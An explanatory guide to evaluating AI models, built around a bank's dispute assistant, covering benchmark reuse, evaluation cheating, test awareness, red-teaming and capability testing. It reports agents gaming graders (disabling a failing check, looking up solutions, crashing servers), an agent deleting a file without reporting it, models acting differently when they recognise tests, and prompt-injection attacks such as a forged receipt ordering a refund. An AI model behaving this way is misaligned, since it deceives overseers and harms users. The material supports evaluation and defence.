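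This reply answers only part of the criticism, because a company can still choose which version to release after seeing the private scores. Votes cast after the release will gradually correct a lucky score, but not tuning to the voters' tastes. A few weeks before the study, Meta had advertised that a special chat version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. LMArena then tightened its rules.

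Reusing a test does not always do this much harm. After researchers had spent years tuning models to the original ImageNet test images, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models' ranking hardly changed, and the team concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Tuning may do less damage when the models differ a lot and nobody fits them to individual test items.

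The bank is in a riskier position, because its engineers can read all 200 questions. If the assistant fails the question about stolen cards abroad, they can add a sentence to its instructions that answers exactly that question. The score rises, but customers with slightly different questions get no benefit. The assistant then scores higher on the familiar questions than on new ones about the same subjects.

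The best protection is to split the suite. Engineers can use one part as often as they like, while a colleague keeps the other for launch decisions. The report should state how many versions the bank tested and how often it used the held-back part, since every use reveals a little about those questions. The bank should also add new questions regularly. Splitting the suite is expensive because the held-back part must be large enough on its own to support a launch decision, which may take hundreds of questions.

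### Shortcuts through the task or the scorer

An agent with tools can sometimes score well without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this "evaluation cheating" and distinguish two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it finds a solution that scores well without doing what the tester intended. Both work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models.

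The bank could run into either kind of problem. If an engineer saves the reference answers in the folder that the assistant searches for documents, the assistant may retrieve them. If the scorer only checks whether "120 days" appears somewhere in the reply, an assistant can pass by listing many possible deadlines.

CAISI used a language model to search its old test logs for cheating and had people confirm the successful cases. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 and o3 had found published solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of fixing the bug that made it fail. On CVE-Bench, agents were meant to exploit a particular security flaw, but some flooded the server with data until it crashed. Successful cheating appeared in 0.1% to 4.8% of the logs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. These figures are lower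 bounds, and unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports far more cheating than CAISI found. The researchers gave 22 models web search tools and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles, then checked every run with a judge model, a keyword search and human review. Without any rule against cheating, 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%) involved it. Those 78 were 15% of all runs, the figure comparable to CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench. CAISI's logs came from older models, and CAISI counted fewer kinds of behaviour as cheating.

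Counting only clean solutions reduced the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%. The ordinary score can therefore be badly misleading, but the lower one underestimates some models' ability. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 puzzles, only 8 of them cleanly. When the researchers told it not to look up solutions, it solved 20, all cleanly. In the first run, it had often looked up answers it could have worked out. Nobody had forbidden this, so the result is better evidence about the test than about the model's willingness to break rules.

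Overall, the share of runs with an attempt to cheat fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with a plain instruction not to cheat, and to 8.5% with a stern warning that listed the forbidden actions. Even with the warning, eight models passed some puzzles by cheating, and they relied less on web searches and more on looking for answers in the test environment. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore recommend technical barriers as well, such as cutting off internet access.

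Cheating can make a model's score almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

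In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company keeps the test items private and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

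The differences at the top of the table are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over scenarios can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other scenarios would have an average rate of 0.8%, so the bank should look at the scenarios closest to its own use. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers, according to Faisal.

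To find cheating in its own tests, the bank has to read the logs of what the agent did, because asking the agent isn't enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating in hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI uses a judge model to scan the logs and also reviews them by hand. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added the keyword search.

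Reading logs takes time, so the bank should start with surprising successes, such as correct answers the assistant gave without opening any of the relevant documents. It should also close the loophole and rerun the test for every model, because marking the shortcut as a failure for one model but missing it for another would make the comparison worse.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test items often contain clues, such as invented names, tidy spelling or an instruction to answer in a strict format. A model that detects these clues may follow the rules more carefully than it would with a customer, and its score on a safety test would then overstate how safely it behaves in use.

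In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 exchanges drawn from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks.

Evaluators also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. This count is harder to interpret for recent models. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evaluation group Apollo Research found that the same model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, as reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The count can't show whether the model notices tests less often or just writes about them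 less often, so a low count is weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

Researchers also disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. The best evidence of an effect comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. When they changed the model's written reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it mentioned being tested and more common if it didn't. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the improvement.

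Anthropic found a more limited effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When its researchers suppressed internal signs that the model recognised a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, but the company still judged the model better aligned than earlier ones. Ulurmak and Kurban are cautious about such general claims, and want each study to state its conditions, its scoring rules and the number of cases behind its percentages. The results so far come from a few models in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the bank can't use them to correct its own scores.

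The difference between how a model answers testers and customers is probably small for factual questions, since there is little reason for it to get the dispute period right for a tester and wrong for a customer. The difference matters more for behaviour, such as whether the assistant promises refunds it can't give. The bank can make test items for behaviour realistic by copying real customer messages, replacing the personal details but keeping the typing errors, and sending them through the app customers use, with the same instructions to the assistant.

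After launching an assistant, a developer can compare its test results with live conversations, but this takes a lot of data when the behaviour is rare. If the assistant makes an improper promise in 0.5% of live replies and behaves the same way in testing, there is a 37% chance that a suite of 200 questions would show no improper promises. With 2,000 questions, that chance would be less than 1 in 20,000, so a clean result would be a good reason to ask how the test differed from real use.

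## Red-teaming: searching for failures that a fixed suite does not contain

Suppose the bank adds 200 published attack prompts to its suite, and the assistant resists 198 of them (99%). A fraudster won't pick prompts at random from that list. If one attempt fails, the fraudster will change it and try again, and needs only one that works.

A fixed suite estimates a rate over its items, whereas a red team looks for the worst thing it can make the system do, so it changes its approach after every failure. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building agents, contrasts the questions "How well did the agent do?" and "Can an attacker make it misbehave?" An agent can do well and still be vulnerable to an attacker, and OpenAI's *Red teaming* notes that mature testing programmes often ask both questions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper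 and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming as often a kind of "existence proof". One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

The two most important attacks here are jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its own rules. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the system reads, such as an email or a web page. The bank's assistant would be exposed to hijacking if it read the receipts that customers attach to disputes, because a forged receipt could contain an instruction to approve the refund.

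### The stages of an exercise

The bank first sets the scope, which covers the system to attack, the harms that matter and what counts as success. The harms might include revealing another customer's data, promising a refund and changing an address. A loose scope produces meaningless results. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten questions about political activities that another study had used as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one question, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, write that tests of a banking chatbot need attacks about banking.

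Next, the bank decides how much access to give attackers. Those who can read the assistant's instructions will probably find more faults per hour than those who see only the chat window, but the report must mention this advantage. The bank should leave its filters on for the main test, and might repeat part of it with them off to see how much the results depend on them. It should also let attackers hold whole conversations with the assistant. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the security vendor Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that single-message and multi-turn tests ranked leading models differently.

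Recruitment depends on skill and incentives. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI paid 127 remote workers, whose education ranged from high school to a PhD, to attack combinations of a system and a type of task. Each person assigned to a combination added $30 to its bounty, which the successful attackers shared. Most combinations had 17 attackers, so a sole winner usually received $510. Because fewer winners meant larger shares, people had a reason to work on hard tasks and keep their methods to themselves. The bank could combine security specialists with dispute staff, who know which false promises would be expensive, and should include some people with no stake in the launch.

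The team uses what it learns from each reply to plan its next attempt. It should log everything, including failures and hours worked, because it will need these records to write the report.

Someone then checks whether each apparently successful attack really worked. An assistant that writes "I have approved your refund" may not have approved anything, so the bank should check its payment records as well as the reply. It should also repeat the attack several times and have a person review any verdict from a judge model.

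After confirming a failure, the bank rates its severity. *Red team Configuration*, a documentation page for the open-source testing tool Promptfoo, lists four levels, from low to critical. A rare failure that exposes thousands of customers' records may deserve a higher rating than a common one that produces a rude reply.

The last stages are repair and retest. If a forged receipt can trigger a refund, blocking one suspicious phrase will stop only attacks that use that phrase, whereas requiring staff to approve refunds prevents the assistant from issuing them on its own. The bank should then replay the old attack, run its ordinary questions to check that the assistant doesn't now refuse real customers, and give the red team time to attack the repaired version. Giskard's *Vulnerability Scanning* describes a feature that turns a successful attack into a permanent regression test.

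### Old attacks and new ones

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, shows how much adaptation can matter. It tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet using AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across text meant to make it do something harmful instead. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

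This version of Claude had resisted previously tested attacks much better than the version before it. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for it, using a random subset of the office tasks, and measured success on held-out ones. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

A report based only on the existing attacks would have shown 89% resistance, but the same model resisted a better attack only 19% of the time. The red team tested that attack on held-out tasks, so its 81% success rate can't come from fitting it to the practice tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system's surroundings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and the 81% can't be used to predict how current models would do. But its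 resistance to known attacks had really improved, and it still did badly against new ones.

CAISI also added harms that AgentDojo had not covered, including running an attacker's program, stealing files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent frequently carried them out, which AgentDojo's original tests could not have shown.

### What repeated attempts reveal

CAISI next looked at five harmful tasks, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

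That rise is smaller than it would be if every case were equally difficult. If each of 25 independent attempts had a 57% chance of success, the chance that all fail would be 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, and the average would be almost exactly 100%. So the cases must have differed in difficulty. For example, if attacks never worked in 20% of cases and worked about 71% of the time in the rest, the average would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. Other mixtures would fit too, but all of them must include cases where even 25 attempts usually fail.

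Because of these differences, the success rate for single attempts is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. Suppose 1% of single attempts succeed against each of two assistants. On the first assistant, every type of attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt. On the second, one type in 100 always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one type at random and tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against the first assistant, but still only a 1% chance against the second. The second assistant has a single fault that the bank could find and repair.

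Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern in two older models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. Raising the temperature hardly changed the average chance that a harmful request would succeed on a single try, except at the highest settings. But it increased the chance of at least one success in 49 tries, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

They also criticise a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each request, whereas the older method was judged on one final reply. Even an attack with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The bank should therefore ask any supplier how many tries per request a success rate is based on, and allow as many in its own tests as a fraudster could make. Locking an account after ten suspicious messages limits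 that number only if opening new accounts is difficult.

### A competition with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on a much larger scale, from a public competition run by Gray Swan with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded.

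Participants attacked agents in 41 scenarios where the agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most of them, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked the action, and a judge model scored the agent's final reply. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, because the website gave the models random names.

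Red-teamers found successful attacks against every model, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was weak (−0.31) and could easily have been due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparing attack success rates across models can help users choose a model for agents.

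A buyer should still look beyond the percentage of attempts that succeed. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was only 0.5%, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one in each of the 37. The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per submission, because participants could try an attack and read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, so a report that gives an "attack success rate" without its denominator is incomplete.

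After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks developed against weak models can therefore make a stronger model look almost invulnerable. If the bank upgrades its model and replays only last year's attacks, it may conclude that the new model is strong when the attacks are just outdated.

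The competition doesn't show how often real attacks succeed. Participants saw the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker often lacks. The organisers also asked suppliers to turn off any extra filters. On the other hand, participants could not build up an attack over several turns. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and commented on its design, although the models' anonymous names made it difficult for participants to favour any supplier.

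These are also late-2025 models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. New rounds can add models and attacks, but these changes make scores hard to compare across rounds.

### A filter with a score of 98.6%

LatticeFlow AI published results in September 2025 that seem much more reassuring. *Open GenAI Models Proven Secure for Enterprise Adoption, New Evaluation Shows* reports security scores for five open models, with and without a filter that blocks malicious inputs. With the filter, DeepSeek R1's score rose from 1.8% to 98.6%, and the other four models rose from between 33.5% and 61.3% to at least 99.4%. All five kept more than 98% "quality of service". LatticeFlow AI did the evaluation with SambaNova (2025), which hosts the models and therefore had a commercial interest in the result.

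The rise from 1.8% to 99.6% in the subheading compares two different models. DeepSeek R1 scored 1.8% without the filter, and Qwen3-32B scored 99.6% with it.

The announcement does not name the filter or describe the attacks in detail. LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails* (2025), a method document from two months earlier, probably describes a similar procedure. Its procedure uses Tensor Trust, a published collection of human-written attacks against language models. Without a filter, the score is the share of attacks that the model resists. With a filter, the software sends only the attack prompts to the filter, and the score is the share that it blocks. The quality score is the share of harmless prompts, drawn from eight public datasets, that the filter lets through.

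Under this method, the attacks come from a fixed list, and nobody revises an attack after the filter blocks it. One security score measures the model's resistance to attacks, and the other measures the filter's ability to recognise them. These scores may understate the protection that the model and filter provide together, since the model might resist some of the attacks that the filter misses. However, the September results can't come from exactly the same test, because the method document gives Qwen3-32B about 25% without a filter, while the announcement gives it 56.3%. The announcement doesn't mention adapted attacks either.

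A filter stopped nearly all the attacks tested and blocked few harmless prompts, so a bank that runs an open model without one has a good reason to try one. The bank should also measure how many harmless messages from its own customers the filter blocks. If it blocked 2% of harmless questions, it would turn away 200 of the bank's 10,000 dispute questions a year. The number would perhaps be higher, because customers who write about stolen cards and fraud may use words that look suspicious.

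"Proven secure" is a much stronger claim. It would require evidence about attackers who know the filter exists and keep changing their approach. The announcement contains no such evidence, so an accurate heading would have been "Filter blocks 98.6% of test attacks on DeepSeek R1". Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adapted attacks got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. No one has publicly reported breaking the configuration that LatticeFlow AI tested, so its resistance to attackers who adapt is unknown.

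### Automated red-teaming

Human teams are slow and expensive, so companies sell software that writes and sends attacks automatically. Promptfoo is a widely used open-source example. OpenAI announced it would acquire Promptfoo, so a bank choosing between OpenAI's models and a competitor's may also want a tool that OpenAI doesn't own.

A Promptfoo user describes the system and chooses plugins, each of which generates attacks on a particular weakness. Strategies then change how the software delivers the attacks, and a grader checks the replies. *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, 11 of which draw on existing research datasets. *Red Team Strategies* separates static strategies, which apply the same transformation every time, from dynamic ones, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each reply. Only the dynamic strategies adapt as a human red team does, and they stop when they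 succeed or run out of budget.

By default, Promptfoo generates five tests per plugin, in English. If a weakness shows up in 20% of such tests, five independent tests will miss it 33% of the time. The default strategies add more attempts, but the bank should generate more tests for the harms it cares about most and also test in the other languages its customers use.

According to Giskard's *How the Scan Works*, its scan also mixes two kinds of generator: some use a language model to invent attacks for the particular agent, while others replay a fixed collection "as-is". Because the invented attacks differ between agents, two suppliers' results may not be comparable. The bank can save one set of attacks and run it on both systems, but that set is then a fixed suite.

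The settings can also change a result even when the system stays the same. Giskard's *Scan API* warns that if a user selects single-turn testing for an agent that holds conversations, the run looks clean for attacks it never tried. Another option leaves out datasets whose licences forbid commercial use, so the same agent scores better. A bank that receives a clean scan should ask for the settings and the list of attacks that ran. Giskard advises users to review the failing conversations and warns that a clean run "is not an exhaustive security assessment".

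It makes sense to run the software on every new version of the assistant and to have human experts test the assistant before launch and after major changes. People can notice that a strange reply about refund limits might lead to something worse, even if no plugin covers it.

Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that adaptive software finds faults a fixed list misses. They trained an attacking model against a fixed version of GPT-5-Mini, rewarding it whenever it made the target break a rule. Its success rate was low at first but rose with training. The attacker improved much more slowly when the researchers added a second model to monitor replies. Against fixed attacks, such extra safeguards had helped the same version little and sometimes made things worse. A bank that relies on a fixed suite can therefore discard a useful defence as well as trust a weak one.

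### What a red team's result leaves open

Even a thorough red-teaming exercise doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The bank's red team might succeed in 5% of its attempts, but most customers aren't trying to trick the assistant. To estimate the number of incidents from that 5%, the bank would need to know how many people will attack the assistant and how skilled they are.

Results also depend heavily on who takes part and for how long. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Every attack in it came from one person, so the competition might have missed the group if that person had not taken part.

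Another team would probably find different faults, and a successful attack may fail when someone repeats it. In the replay, many attacks failed against the same models they had worked on before. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, which makes it hard to use as evidence in an audit. The bank can at least save the exact prompts, model version and settings, and report how often each confirmed attack worked in, say, 20 repeats.

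Red-teaming results are hardest to interpret when no attack succeeds. If an attack on the assistant works in 0.5% of attempts, as in the competition's best case, a team that makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of finding nothing. More attempts help, but the bank can't use the 3/n rule to turn 1,000 failed attempts into an upper limit on the true rate, because the rule assumes a random sample and the attempts reflect only the ideas this team had. The bank can usefully report that four specialists spent 80 hours with full access to the instructions and found no way to trigger a refund, but it can't conclude from this that the assistant is impossible to hijack.

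### Measuring an improvement

Red-teaming can nevertheless measure progress if the testers keep the conditions similar. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to handle conflicting instructions better, so that it would follow the company running the system when a user tried to override its rules. Their paid red-teamers then attacked three versions on the same kinds of tasks:

| Version | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a successful attack |
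|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% |
| Retrained model | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% |
| Retrained model with a monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% |

Red-teamers made more attempts against the retrained model and still succeeded on far fewer tasks, so a lack of effort can't explain the drop. If the tasks were independent, the 24.5-point fall would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The further 4.6-point fall after OpenAI added the monitor is less certain, with a margin of about 5 points. Both margins are probably too small, because each person attacked several combinations and a skilled attacker may have succeeded on many of them. The tasks also resembled the model's training tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of task.

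On one of OpenAI's fixed internal tests of prompt injection, the retrained model's score rose from 44% to 100%. Because the score could not go any higher, the test could not show whether the monitor helped. The red team was still successfully attacking the retrained model on more than one task in ten, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the fixed test covered different tasks.

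## Capability evaluation and field testing

The bank has now tested how well its assistant answers questions about disputes and resists attackers, but it still doesn't know what else the assistant could do. The underlying model can probably write software and query databases, and the suite covers neither. The bank also doesn't know whether customers file their disputes correctly after talking to the assistant, because the tests cover only its replies.

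Capability evaluation measures what a model can do under good conditions, including tasks its owner never intended it for. Field testing shows what happens when real people use the system. A fixed suite run with default settings is a poor substitute for either.

### Bringing out what a model can do

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the testers set it up badly. Suppose a model calculates 60% of foreign-currency refunds correctly, but 90% once it can use a calculator. A tester who reports only the 60% may conclude that the model can't do the job. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and effort so that a test shows the ability a model has. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as a series of experiments and recommends dividing the test items into three sets that don't overlap:

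- The exploratory set has perhaps two to five items. Testers use it to try things by hand and see how the model behaves.
- The tuning set typically has 70% to 80% of the items. Testers use it to compare prompts, settings and tools.
- The evaluation set typically has 20% to 30%. Testers don't look at it during tuning and use it only for the final score.

The network counts tuning on the final items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

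The bank could split its 200 dispute questions into 4, 146 and 50. But a score of 94% on 50 questions has a margin of error of almost 7 points, too wide for a launch decision. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the total. If the bank writes the 630 or so questions needed for a launch decision, it can keep all of them for evaluation and tune on another 150.

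Testers should record every setting they tried, why they tried it, how it affected the results and why they kept or dropped it. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them. Without these records, a reader can't tell whether one supplier's model scored higher because it was better or because testers spent more time on its prompt. The network wants the scoring to be identical for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. In that case, the bank should give each candidate about the same amount of tuning.

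Refusals and degraded copies can also make a capable model look weak. Testers can find refusals by reading the transcripts of failed attempts. The network suggests detecting degraded copies by comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the same models' time horizons (the length of task they complete half the time) on the same tasks in Vivaria, METR's own testing software, and in Inspect, the software from the UK's AISI that METR has moved to. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 minutes with Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 minutes with Inspect. Both models' task scores were significantly higher with Vivaria, and METR thinks the tools and prompts used with Vivaria suited them slightly better.

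The other three models showed no significant difference. On a newer set of tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, so the advantage had disappeared. A set-up that improves one model's performance on one set of tasks may not help with other models or tasks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, it is a 4-hour task.

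METR first adjusts the agent's set-up on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write this curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 1-hour task, 50% for a 4-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, which METR also reports, is therefore 1 hour.

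A 4-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The figure doesn't mean that an agent can do half of what an experienced employee does in four hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it times are as new to the material as a freelancer would be.

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

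A time horizon measured at 50% success has little bearing on the bank's 95% threshold. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Longer horizons and weaker measurements

In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, so a capability test of last year's model is a poor guide to what this year's model can do.

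The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

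Measuring how long people take on long tasks is also expensive. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January suite that take people 8 hours or more, only 5 had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time. That could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

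Work that depends on judgment is even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. A year ago METR rated models' work on these tasks "clearly below the bar", but it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

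Outsiders have checked how much METR's estimates depend on its choices. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. For example, accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time too.

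METR's results also depend on its choice of tasks. When it enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The evidence that horizons are growing rapidly is strong, but the difference between a 20-hour and a 24-hour horizon is not a good reason for a buyer to choose one model over another.

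### A government test of Kimi K3

Governments test for abilities that could endanger people other than the model's users. In July 2026 the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which anyone could download and modify it. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

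The testing began with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. Early milestones include reproducing a crash. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

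Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, and an average of 76% for the top US models. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also used The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a simulated network that contains vulnerabilities. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5.

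Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable models had done so in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 2% to 40%, so the average step reached is better evidence of the difference between the models. But the single success proves that Kimi K3 can complete the attack. The institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

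The range was easier than most real targets in some ways. Nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm had no consequences for the attacker, and its builders had built in a route to the end. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's ability was less precise than their estimates for other models because it came from ExploitBench alone. For fuller assessments, AISI combines ranges with narrow tasks that test particular skills at four levels of difficulty.

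The institutes had turned off the US models' system-level safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, and the public versions may differ less in how much they could help a criminal.

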